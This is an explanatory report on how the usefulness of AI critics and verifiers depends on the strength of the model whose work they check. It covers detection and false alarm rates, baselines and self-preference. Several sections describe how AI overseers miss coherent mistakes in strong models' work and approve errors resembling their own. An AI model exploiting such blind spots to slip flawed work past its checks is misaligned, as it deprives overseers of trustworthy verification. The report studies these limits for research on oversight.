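# How the usefulness of AI critics varies with the quality of the work they review

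## What does an AI critic do, and how is its usefulness measured?

An AI critic is a language model that reads a piece of work, usually another model's answer to a task, and describes what is wrong with it, often suggesting fixes. The author, also called the generator, actor or policy, is the model or person whose work the critic reads. The critic's text is a critique, and the author's new version is a revision. One model can be both author and critic, which is called self-critique or self-refinement. Developers use critics because first answers are often flawed and human reviewers are slow, expensive or, on hard material, unable to check them.

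*Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Yang, Harris and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a scheduling task. A traveller starts in San Francisco's Castro district at 9:00 and has two people to meet. Ronald is in Chinatown from 9:30 to 11:30 and needs 75 minutes. Nancy is on Nob Hill from 11:15 to 12:00 and needs 30. The author model's plan schedules Ronald from 9:30 to 10:30, which is only 60 minutes, and Nancy from 10:50 to 11:20, which starts before she is available. A critic with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) caught only the first error, while a critic with 32 billion caught both. A correct revision would schedule Ronald from 9:30 to 10:45 and Nancy from 11:15 to 11:45. An author model that fixed only the error the smaller critic caught would still fail, because the benchmark gives no credit to a plan that breaks any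 constraint.

### Four uses of a critic

The simplest use of a critic is filtering. The critic judges only whether each piece of work is correct, and the system discards whatever the critic flags as incorrect and leaves the rest unchanged. A critic that gives only this verdict is called a verifier.

In the scheduling example, the critique goes back to the author, who tries to use it to revise the work. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, covers critics that guide revision while a model is still in training and when a finished model answers questions.

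In training, the author learns from the critic's output. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, had an author revise its own drafts in response to critiques, kept the revisions that a judge model preferred to the drafts, and trained the author to write that way on the first attempt. The critic's usefulness here depends on how much of the improvement the author keeps when it writes without the critic.

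The last use of a critic is to help a human judge. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people who saw model-written critiques of summaries found 50% more flaws than people who did not.

A critic can be good for one of these purposes and poor for another. Filtering requires accurate verdicts but no explanations, while revision requires an author who can carry out the advice. So a claim that critics help more on weak work, or on strong work, means little unless we know what the critic is used for.

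### Why the quality of the work could matter in either direction

A weak author's work leaves more to fix, and the mistakes may be easier to see. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) notes that critiques mainly help when the first attempt has failed, and a weak author fails often. But an author that cannot solve a task may be unable to make the repair even when a critic spells it out. On *RefineBench* (2025), a test of how well models revise their answers, explicit feedback brought large improvements for most models but not for the smaller ones.

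A strong author can follow instructions, but it makes few mistakes, and those may be hard to spot. Most of its work is sound, so a critic that raises false alarms will raise most of them against good work.

Simple bookkeeping keeps these effects apart. Let p be the author's pass rate, the share of its attempts that are correct. Let d be the critic's detection rate, the share of flawed pieces that it flags, and f the repair rate, the share of correctly flagged pieces that the author then puts right. Let a be the false alarm rate, the share of sound pieces that the critic flags by mistake, and h the chance that such a false alarm leads the author to spoil a sound piece. If the author revises only flagged work, then

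net gain = (1 − p) × d × f − p × a × h

The first product is the share of all pieces that the critic and author together repair, and the second is the share they ruin. The formula is this report's own, not a published result. The values below are illustrative, though the drop in detection from 0.68 to 0.17 is based on a measured drop. Every row uses a false alarm rate of 0.1 and a 0.3 chance of spoiling.

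| Author | Pass rate p | Detection d | Repair f | Repaired | Spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.038 | 0.002 | +0.04 |
| Weak | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.238 | 0.009 | +0.23 |
| Strong | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.009 | 0.027 | −0.02 |

By these numbers, the critic is most useful to an author of middling ability. It finds four out of five flaws in the very weak author's work, but the work barely improves because that author can repair only one flagged piece in twenty. It makes the strong author's work slightly worse.

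The low detection rate causes only part of that harm. If the critic still caught 68% of the strong author's mistakes, the net gain would be positive but less than 0.01, because there are few mistakes to catch and nine pieces in ten are exposed to false alarms. The two products are equal at a pass rate of df / (df + ah), above which the critic does more harm than good. This break-even pass rate is 0.92 with the weak author's detection and repair rates and 0.74 with the strong author's.

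The same numbers give a different ranking if the system discards flagged pieces instead of sending them back. Among the pieces that remain, the share that is correct rises from 5% to 19% for the very weak author, from 30% to 55% for the weak one, and from 90% to just under 91% for the strong one. The share nearly quadruples for the very weak author, who could do almost nothing with a critique, but this requires discarding three in four attempts. The filter is nearly useless for the strong author because about five in six of its flags fall on sound work.

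### A published relative of the formula

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the closest work in the literature. It studies self-correction without a separate critic, in which the researchers asked the model the same question again. Accuracy afterwards equals the starting accuracy times the share of right answers the model keeps, plus the starting error rate times the share of wrong answers it corrects. Subtracting the starting accuracy leaves the same two parts as the formula above, repairs minus losses.

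Their figures for GSM8k, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, show how much starting accuracy matters. After self-correction, the accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, rose from 71.0% to 78.1%, while that of GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model at the time, fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. GPT-4 Turbo kept a larger share of its correct answers (96.8%, against 91.7% for Llama), but it started with far more correct answers to lose and far fewer wrong ones to fix. If it had started at 71% and kept and fixed answers at the same rates, it would have gained about 4.7 points. A model with Llama's rates and GPT-4 Turbo's starting accuracy would have lost about 4.9. These estimates assume that the rates don't change with starting accuracy, which they might well do, but they show that a change in accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model corrects itself.

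Several other works report the two parts separately. *S²R* (2025), on teaching models to check their own answers, measures the share of initially incorrect answers that become correct and the share of initially correct answers that become incorrect. *RealCritic* (2025) judges critiques by the corrections they lead to and counts changes in both directions. The separation matters because a net figure near zero can hide many changes in both directions. *After the Fix* (2026) compares agents given a record of earlier work with agents given a corrected version of that record. In one setting the success rate was 45% with either record, but ten tasks had gone from failure to success and ten from success to failure. A developer who looked only at the average would discard a tool that could be useful if there were a way to tell the two groups of tasks apart in advance.

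### Three ways to score a critic

Researchers can score the verdict, the critique or the revision, and the scores need not agree.

*CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) scores verdicts with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong answers that the critic flags, which is the detection rate). F1 is a sensible way to compare critics on one fixed set of answers, which is how the paper's main comparison uses it. It is a poor way to compare a critic's results across authors, because precision depends on how many wrong answers there are to flag. A critic that catches 68% of flaws and raises false alarms on 10% of sound work, whoever the author is, would have an F1 score of 0.79 on an author with a pass rate of 0.3 but 0.53 on an author with a pass rate of 0.9. Reporting the detection and false alarm rates side by side avoids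 this problem.

A person or a judge model can score the critique itself on qualities such as accuracy and specificity. *EnGRICH* (2026) notes that scores comparing a critique with a reference text do not fully capture whether anyone can act on the critique. Kim and colleagues therefore measured three things on a ten-point scale: the critique's quality as rated by a judge model, the author's adherence to it, and the improvement in the text. When they gave an author model of 8 billion parameters a critic of 32 billion instead of 8 billion, rated quality rose by 0.13, adherence fell by 0.22, and the improvement in the text grew by only 0.09.

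The third approach scores the critique by what happens next. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, call their method Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization and build it on a quantity named critique utility. The utility of a critique is the probability that a revision written with its help is preferable to the original draft. To estimate it, the author writes five revisions from the same critique, and a judge model compares each with the draft twice, swapping the order in which the two appear because judge models tend to favour a position. A win for the revision counts 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and the utility is the average of the ten results. Yu and colleagues then use that number as the reward when they train the critic. (For testing they take a single revision and a different judge.)

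Their human evaluation gives some reason to judge critiques by the revisions they lead to rather than by rating them directly. Evaluators preferred the trained critic's critiques in 66.0% of cases and those of a 70-billion-parameter model not trained as a critic in 15.5%. When they compared the resulting revisions, the trained critic's lead was much smaller, at 43.0% to 23.5%.

Critique utility also has limits. It measures how often a revision is better than the draft, but not how much better, so a small improvement counts as much as a large one. It also compares the revision with the draft, when the more informative comparison is often with what the author would have written on a second pass without the critique.

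### What would have happened without the critique

Authors improve their work on a second pass without any help, so a critic's score should be compared with the score for unaided revision. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, authors who revised with no critique scored a utility of 72.6 (on a scale of 100, where 50 means no improvement on balance). Those who received critiques from an untrained model with 7 billion parameters scored 70.8, which is well above 50 but slightly below the score for revising alone. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) raises a similar doubt about earlier reports that models improve their own writing, because the first drafts may just have been poor.

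Kim and colleagues ran the most careful version of this check. They had one author revise the same set of drafts on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks, under four conditions. The average score rose by 0.97 points with no critique, 1.01 with a stock critique that asked for better clarity and relevance, 0.55 with a real critique of a different draft, and 2.78 with a critique of the draft itself. About a third of the 2.78-point gain therefore came from revising alone, and the rest depended on the critique being about the draft under revision.

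A tougher baseline is to have the author start again without seeing the draft. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested this with small code-writing models on 378 programming tasks. The feedback was output from failed tests rather than a critic's prose, but the same logic applies. The smallest model in the main experiment solved 56.6% of tasks on the first try. It reached 68.8% with up to eight retries in which it saw its failed program and the test output, and 74.9% with the same number of blind retries, in which it didn't see the failed program. Verma attributes the lower score with feedback to anchoring, because models that saw their failed program returned nearly the same one in 33 to 68% of retries, compared with 2 to 14% when they started fresh.

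This is a serious problem for comparing weak and strong authors because the size of the effect depends on the author. Verma also found that showing a model its failed program and telling it only that the program was wrong lowered performance by 13.8 points for the weakest model, which started at 20.1%, and by 1.9 points for the strongest, which started at 70.9%. A study that leaves out blind retries will therefore overstate the benefit of feedback for all authors, and most of all for weak ones.

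Fresh attempts are not always a fair comparison. Verma's setup counts a task as solved if any attempt passes the tests, which requires a way to recognise the good attempt. Essays and research reports have no such test, so revision without a critique is the more natural baseline for them. Critiques can also beat resampling. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), an agent early in training on a simulated shopping site gained 6.54 points of reward from a critique-guided second attempt and 0.81 from a plain second attempt on the same budget. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) found that critiques helped revision, but perhaps not enough to compete with alternatives given equal computing power.

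The baseline can also be too low. In one part of *After the Fix*, corrected records turned 46 tasks from failure to success, but the agent had already succeeded on 22 of them with no such record. The uncorrected records had made the agent fail on those 22, so the corrections only restored the earlier result.

### Points gained and share of the gap closed

An author that scores 30% can gain up to 70 percentage points, while one that scores 90% can gain at most 10. Comparing critics by raw points gained therefore favours those that review weak work, regardless of how good their critiques are.

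Physics teachers met this problem decades ago. Hake's *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort* divides a class's gain by the largest gain it could have made. A class that goes from 44% to 63% has gained 19 points out of a possible 56, a normalized gain of 0.34. In the three illustrative cases above, the critic closes 4% of the gap to a perfect score for the very weak author and 33% for the weak one. For the strong author it widens the gap by 19%, which makes a loss of two points out of 100 sound much worse.

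That last figure reflects a weakness of the measure. When the starting score is high, the denominator is small, so even a slight drop produces a large negative value. An author that falls from 95% to 90% has a normalized gain of −1, and for an author with a perfect starting score any fall gives minus infinity. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) describes these faults and adds that the measure can be biased towards those who start high or those who start low, though earlier studies disagree about which. Yang, Zhang and colleagues offer an alternative for models, which places the final accuracy between a lower and an upper bound that both depend on the starting accuracy. On their scale, 0.5 means no change. The Llama model scores about 0.67 and GPT-4 Turbo about 0.37.

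Whether a critic appears more useful to weak or strong authors can depend on whether its benefit is measured in points gained or as a share of the possible improvement. Yu and colleagues report critique utility separately for each author. With their smallest trained critic, raw utility was 70.0 for the weakest author and 92.1 for the strongest, so critiques seem more useful to the strongest. But compared with what each author achieved without a critique, the critic added 11.3 points for the weakest and only 4.6 for the strongest. As a share of the gap between the no-critique score and the maximum, the strongest author gained more, at 37% against 27%. On a separate ten-point score for text quality, the gains over revision without a critique were nearly equal, at 0.48 for the weakest author and 0.43 for the strongest.

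Sometimes every reasonable measure shows the same difference, which makes the difference believable. Their trained critic with 8 billion parameters added 23.9 points for the weakest author and 1.6 for the strongest. The weakest author also gained more as a share of the gap (58% against 13%) and in text quality.

Raw counts also help show how large a gain is. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) concludes that an explicit critique stage is especially useful for weaker models, partly because a small model's score rose from 0% to 6.67% on a 2025 mathematics contest. That contest has 30 problems, so the model solved two more.

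### Noisy starting scores

Suppose a judge model scores a hundred drafts whose true quality is 6 out of 10, and each score is randomly two points too high or two points too low. Half the drafts score 4 and half score 8. If the judge scores the same drafts again without any revision, both groups average 6, so the "weak" drafts gain two points and the "strong" ones lose two. A critic that had commented on all the drafts between the two rounds would seem to have greatly improved the weak ones and damaged the strong ones.

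This is regression to the mean. A well-known example comes from medicine, where many trials of blood-pressure drugs reported that patients with the highest initial readings benefited most. According to *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, this pattern disappeared under a suitable analysis. The cause is partly arithmetic. A gain is the final score minus the starting score, so any error in the starting score enters the gain with its sign reversed. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, show that change and starting score are always correlated, and usually negatively. We should therefore expect a plot of improvement against initial quality to slope downward even if the critic helps everyone equally.

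The problem remains even when marking is exact. If an author solves a task half the time and is asked to retry only its failed attempts, about half the new attempts will succeed even without a critique. The solution is to estimate the author's success rate from attempts other than those it revises. Leaving a random portion of the drafts without a critique also helps, because the improvement from retrying alone then appears in both groups and cancels out when they are compared.

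### Hard tasks and weak authors

A pass rate depends on both the author and the tasks. A small model on school arithmetic and a large one on olympiad problems may both score 30%, but there is no reason to think that a critic would do equally well on their mistakes. Yang, Harris and colleagues left out scheduling problems with more than five people and logic puzzles with more than ten cells because even their largest model struggled with them. This is reasonable, but the same models would have counted as weaker authors on the full benchmarks.

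Giving every author the same tasks removes the most obvious form of this confusion, but authors can still differ in which of those tasks they fail. Suppose there are 70 easy tasks and 30 hard ones. A weak author fails 40 of the easy tasks and all 30 hard ones, for a pass rate of 0.3. A strong author fails only 10 of the hard ones, for a pass rate of 0.9. Suppose also that the critic catches 90% of mistakes on easy tasks and 20% on hard tasks, no matter who made them. It will detect 60% of the weak author's flawed answers and 20% of the strong author's. Detection falls by two thirds because the strong author fails only hard tasks, even though its mistakes on those tasks are no harder to catch than the weak author's.

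A developer deciding whether to run a critic on a strong model's output may not need to know the cause, because the critic misses most of the mistakes either way. But the cause matters a great deal for predicting results on other tasks or with a better critic. To separate the two causes, an experimenter has to compare mistakes that different authors made on the same task, or on tasks of equal difficulty by some independent standard.

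## Are mistakes in strong work harder for a critic to find?

When weak and strong authors fail at the same tasks, critics miss far more of the strong authors' mistakes. The main evidence comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 15 models, the smallest with 2 billion parameters and the strongest GPT-4o. Each model served as both author and verifier. The tasks, from 12 benchmarks, were 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems in ordinary language. Every task had a known answer, which the researchers used to grade the authors' work but never showed to the verifiers.

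Each author attempted each problem 64 times, and the researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the average pass rate across all authors. To compare detection rates, the researchers kept only the problems that every author got wrong at least once, then drew one wrong answer per author for each problem. Every author's mistakes therefore came from the same problems in the same proportions, which separates the effect of author strength from that of task difficulty. The comparison leaves out the easiest problems, which the best authors never got wrong.

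When the open model Qwen2.5-72B checked maths answers, it flagged 68% of the wrong ones from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The contrast is especially clear for this pair, but nearly every verifier caught a smaller share of errors as the models writing the answers got stronger, in all three subject areas. Verifiers already accepted correct answers at a high rate, and that rate rose slightly with stronger models, so a verifier reviewing a strong model accepts nearly all of its answers, whether they are right or wrong.

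The pattern held when Zhou and colleagues changed the verifier's instructions, in one version telling it to solve the problem first, and when they used a 235-billion-parameter verifier. Two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before the verdict, also caught fewer of the strong authors' mistakes, though their detection rates did not fall as low.

### Contradictions and coherent mistakes

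One of the maths problems shows what the verifiers were missing. Paul and Jesse each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the question is how likely the sum is to be even. The only even prime is 2, so the sum is even if both pick 2 (1 chance in 36) or both pick odd primes (25 in 36). The answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly and noted that a 2 and an odd prime make an odd sum, but then added that case to the others and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B, as the verifier, identified the contradiction and found the right answer. On the same problem, GPT-4o left out the case where both pick 2, reasoned correctly from there and answered 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B called this solution "logically sound and mathematically accurate".

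The verifier could solve the problem, and did when it read the weaker author's answer, but GPT-4o's answer gave it no reason to try. A critic can find a contradiction by reading the text, but it has to work through the problem itself to notice a missing case.

To see whether the example was typical, the researchers had a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, check nearly 99,000 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic errors of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers. These faults were rarer in wrong answers from stronger authors. This supports the explanation, though GPT-4.1-mini may itself overlook contradictions in well-written text. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes the same problem in much more advanced work, where one false claim in the middle of a proof can leave every later step valid in itself and no obvious sign of the error.

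Strong authors may also remove their obvious mistakes before a critic reads the work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched models' answers for signs of self-checking, such as "wait" and "let me check". These phrases appeared in 96% of answers by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1 to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If this checking works at all, the mistakes left in a reasoning model's answer are the ones it missed.

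### Hard tasks mainly cause false alarms

Task difficulty had a different effect. As problems got harder, verifiers rejected more of the correct answers, but for ordinary models the detection rate showed no consistent trend. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, a verifier rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so their own mistakes can lead them to reject correct work. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, then Bob moves a random ball back. The question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. A small model correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o rejected the answer because it had calculated 1/5. Among the correct answers to hard problems that GPT-4o wrongly rejected, 39.1% involved this kind of solving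 mistake in its reasoning.

Detection suffers less because a verifier can flag a wrong answer without knowing the right one. If the author answers 12, the verifier calculates 15 and the truth is 20, the verifier still correctly rejects the author's answer. This fails when the author and verifier reach the same wrong answer, which happens by chance on questions with few options. With three options, two models that both choose wrongly at random will agree half the time. On some hard multiple-choice problems, the verifiers did worse than guessing.

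The two reasoning models were a partial exception. They too accepted more correct answers on easier problems, but they also caught more mistakes there.

### How much a filter gains

Detection and false alarm rates determine how much a filter improves an author's answers. Take an author with pass rate p and a verifier with false alarm rate a and detection rate d. Of all the author's answers, a share p(1 − a) are correct and accepted, while (1 − p)(1 − d) are wrong and accepted. If the system discards the rest, then

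accuracy of accepted answers = p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − d))

The gain is this accuracy minus p. Lu and colleagues call it verifier gain and compared it with the actual improvements for 144 pairs of authors and verifiers. Each author kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer, up to a limit. The formula predicted the improvements better with a limit of ten attempts than with three, as expected, because it assumes unlimited attempts.

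The examples below use the detection rates of 0.68 and 0.17 from the maths problems, with illustrative pass rates and false alarm rates.

| Author | p | a | d | Share accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 33% | 0.05 | +0.03 |
| Weak | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 46% | 0.52 | +0.22 |
| Strong | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 93% | 0.82 | +0.02 |

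A filter multiplies the odds that an answer is right by (1 − a)/(1 − d), which is 2.5 for the two weaker authors and 1.14 for the strong one. The very weak author starts at odds of 1:49, so it is still wrong about 95% of the time after filtering. The strong author's odds rise from 4:1 to about 4.6:1.

If the verifier still caught 68% of the strong author's mistakes, the gain would be 0.12 instead of 0.02. About half of the difference in gain between the weak and the strong author comes from lower detection, and the other half comes from the strong author having fewer wrong answers to remove. Even a verifier that was equally good with every author would help most when the author's pass rate was in the middle of the range. With a multiplier of 2.5, the largest gain comes at a pass rate of 0.39.

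The experiments also showed a peak. When Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter answers to 181 fairly easy maths problems, with an average pass rate between 0.7 and 0.8, weak-to-medium authors gained the most. Gemma2-9B started 10.3 points behind the larger Gemma2-27B and ended 2.5 points behind. This is a favourable case, since across the full sets of problems filtering mostly closed 30 to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger author.

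An earlier paper, *Mind the Gap* (2024), reported that a fixed verifier helps less as the model whose work it checks gets larger, and attributed this to errors that are harder to detect. That evidence was weaker, because the larger models might also have made fewer errors.

Lu and colleagues compared nine benchmarks and found that using a different model as the verifier brought larger gains on benchmarks where the models being checked did better. This seems to suggest that mistakes in strong work are not harder to find, but the comparison is between tasks, and some tasks are easier to check than others. For example, anyone can confirm that a completed Sudoku follows the rules, but checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as supplying it.

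### When a stronger verifier did not help

Across all problems, verifiers that were better at solving the problems were also better at judging answers. This relationship was close to a straight line on problems of medium difficulty, but on hard maths problems balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, even for verifiers that were better at solving them. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of correct answers accepted, so guessing scores 50%.

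Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o as a filter with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. The two brought similar gains when the author was strong or when the problems were very easy or very hard. Neither model helped much in those conditions, which makes the result less encouraging for small verifiers. With strong authors, both missed most of the mistakes, and the gain peaked at about 0.1.

Moving from a 7-billion-parameter model to GPT-4o did not solve the problem in these tests. GPT-4o was the strongest verifier tested, and much better models have appeared since, so a stronger verifier might still solve it.

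### Does the pattern depend on answer keys?

All of these tasks have a single correct answer, but much of the work people want critics to review does not. The benchmark *CriticEval* covers nine tasks, including translation, summarising and general conversation as well as maths and code. For each, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected answers of low, medium and high quality, and human annotators classified the errors. Obvious errors made up 75% of the errors in low-quality answers and 20% of those in high-quality answers. Subtle errors made up 9% in low-quality answers and 48% in high-quality ones.

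The models' written critiques scored 5.14 out of 10 on average for low-quality answers, 4.76 for medium and 4.66 for high. This trend matches the maths results, but half a point is a small difference. The classification of errors is also partly circular, because the researchers defined a subtle error as one that is hard to critique. When the models instead gave each answer a numerical score, they agreed with human raters slightly more on medium-quality answers than on low-quality ones. Lan and colleagues explain that people gave the worst answers scores near 1, while the models scored them higher.

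Answer keys contain mistakes, which can make strong authors' errors look harder to detect than they are. When the key to a maths problem is wrong, a strong author will often give the true answer. The researchers will label that answer as wrong and a good verifier will accept it, which counts as a missed error. A weak author is more likely to give an answer that really is wrong, so the same faulty key lowers the measured detection rate less for its work. Faulty keys could therefore produce some of the observed pattern, though it would take a great many of them to account for a drop from 68% to 17%.

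Human grading avoids this problem. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems step by step, which took more than 500 hours. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models at the time, wrote the solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest, with 4 of its 72 solutions entirely correct. When the three models acted as critics, they all found Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes the easiest to catch.

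However, stronger authors' mistakes were not always harder to catch. Gemini 2.5 Pro's were the hardest, even though GPT-5 produced more fully correct solutions. The comparison also pools each author's mistakes across all its solutions, so a strong author's mistakes may come disproportionately from the hardest problems.

### Better critics catch much more

*Hard2Verify* also shows how much the choice of critic matters. Pandit and colleagues report the ordinary average and the harmonic mean of two rates: the share of wrong steps that a critic flags and the share of sound steps that it accepts. Working backwards from these figures gives the following approximate rates.

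| Critic | Wrong steps flagged | Sound steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 79% | 6% |

Qwen2.5-72B, which caught 17% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers in the earlier experiment, did about equally badly here on the work of much stronger authors, while GPT-5 caught nearly four in five of the same mistakes. The mistakes were hard for a critic of Qwen2.5-72B's generation to find, but not for every critic. False alarms hardly differed between critics, so the better ones were not just flagging more work indiscriminately.

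Extra reasoning also helped gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The harmonic mean of its two rates rose from 61 at its lowest reasoning setting to 75 at its highest.

Results from more recent models support the same conclusion. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the weakest critic to 87.7% for the best. Nearly all of the difference between small and large models came from missed flaws. The small models' miss rate on flawed proofs was 13.3 percentage points higher, while their false alarm rate differed by only 1.1 points.

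The missed flaws resembled the primes example. Sometimes a critic repeated the author's faulty reasoning and approved it. Sometimes it supplied an argument missing from the proof and didn't mention the gap.

Naik and colleagues then looked for instructions that would prevent these failures. One told the critic to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was more than trivial, so that the critic's habit of filling gaps would help reveal errors. With a set of 12 such instructions, gpt-oss-120B identified 137 of 140 known errors. This result overstates how well the method works, because the search for instructions used the same 140 proofs and an error counted as identified if the model caught it with any one of the 12. With the strictest instruction alone, the model identified 108 errors, and individual instructions led it to raise false alarms on as many as 37.3% of sound proofs.

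A more practical version combined 12 judgements and accepted a proof only if at least 8 were favourable. On one set of proofs, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, from 75.5% to 85.2%. So the small critics could have found many of the flaws they missed, but a general request to check the proof was not enough for them to find these.

These results don't show that better critics find strong authors' mistakes as easily as weak authors' mistakes. The olympiad study still found the weakest author's mistakes easiest to catch, and the proof study did not compare authors. The newer results do show that 17% is not a fixed detection rate for strong work. A critic's reading ability matters less where software tests or a proof checker can determine whether the work is correct.

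Critics can seem much better at finding mistakes when the errors are planted. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), models that reviewed other models' work caught between 99.3% and 100% of the planted errors on average. Each of those errors broke a single stated requirement, and the evidence was in plain view. Both features make an error easier to find, and a coherent mistake in a strong author's proof has neither.

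### When author and critic make the same mistakes

A critic that solves the problem for itself will catch a wrong answer unless it makes the same mistake as the author. Its usefulness therefore depends on how often their mistakes coincide, as well as on how good the critic is.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure for this. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if they have nothing in common. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement that unrelated models of the same accuracy would show:

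similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of zero means the models agree no more than they would by chance. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement, and the calculation uses the probability each model gives to each option.

Nine models judged other models' free-text answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, without seeing the correct answers. They approved more answers from models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Similarity still correlated with approval after controlling for accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. Approval rates include both right and wrong answers, so this is only indirect evidence about how well the models detect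 mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when different companies developed them. Harder questions explained little of the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found more overlap in errors among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or basic design. A stronger critic makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may be the same as the author's, which would offset some of the benefit of its greater accuracy.

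Newer models still share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judge models. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate frontier models, including those from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that shared errors persisted in each company's more expensive model. Some of these "errors" may reflect unclear marking rules or disagreement among the human raters, but that paper's data could not separate the causes.

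The most direct evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who paired 37 models with different critics. They found that filtering answers with a critic helped most when the critic came from a different family than the model that wrote the answer, less when both came from the same family, and least when a model judged its own work. Models accepted each other's wrong answers more often when their solutions were more alike. Training that improved models' reasoning made them better at critiquing other families but more likely to approve their own mistakes.

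A model might also accept its own mistakes because they are convincing to everyone. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested this with six models that answer questions about medical images. Every model judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model wrote them, and the analysis adjusted for lenient critics and for models whose mistakes fool everybody. All six still favoured their own mistakes, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times higher than for comparable mistakes by others. A model that accepted half of the others' mistakes would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

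On average, these six small models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers, so a weak author's mistakes can be very hard to catch for a critic with the same weaknesses. Asking the models to solve the problem again without seeing their original answer did not help much, because they repeated the mistake or gave a compatible answer 79% of the time.

Asking the same critic repeatedly has a similar limit. Suppose a critic accepts 83% of a strong author's mistakes, and the system keeps only answers that pass ten separate checks. If the checks were independent, only 16% of the mistakes would survive. But suppose the critic always accepts 80% of the mistakes and accepts each of the others 15% of the time. A single check still accepts 83% of the mistakes on average, but 80% remain after ten checks. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this problem mathematically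 and concludes that developers must measure a critic's blind spots on the author's own mistakes, since tests on artificial errors or another model's errors will miss them. Pandit and colleagues saw a similar effect in practice, where a majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgements by one model was hardly better than a single judgement.

A critic from a different model family is sometimes as useful as a stronger one. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a critic from a different family but the same size as the answering model identified wrong answers as well as a much stronger critic did on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On TriviaQA, where models must recall facts without options to choose from, the stronger critic did better because it had knowledge that the answering model lacked. A weaker critic can also help. In one test in *Weak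 Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), critiques from a weaker model raised a stronger model's first-attempt score from 71.67% to 75%.

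## Who makes better use of a critique, a weak author or a strong one?

Finding a flaw helps only if the author can fix it. An early paper, *CritiqueLLM* (Ke, Wen and colleagues, 2023), suggested that strong and weak authors have opposite problems. In its experiment, ChatGPT revised its answers to a set of difficult questions after reading critiques from different models, and GPT-4 scored the answers before and after. The average score rose from 6.385 to 6.545 with GPT-4's critiques and to 6.530 with those of a critic the researchers had trained, but fell to 6.300 when ChatGPT critiqued itself. On logical reasoning, all three critics made the answers worse.

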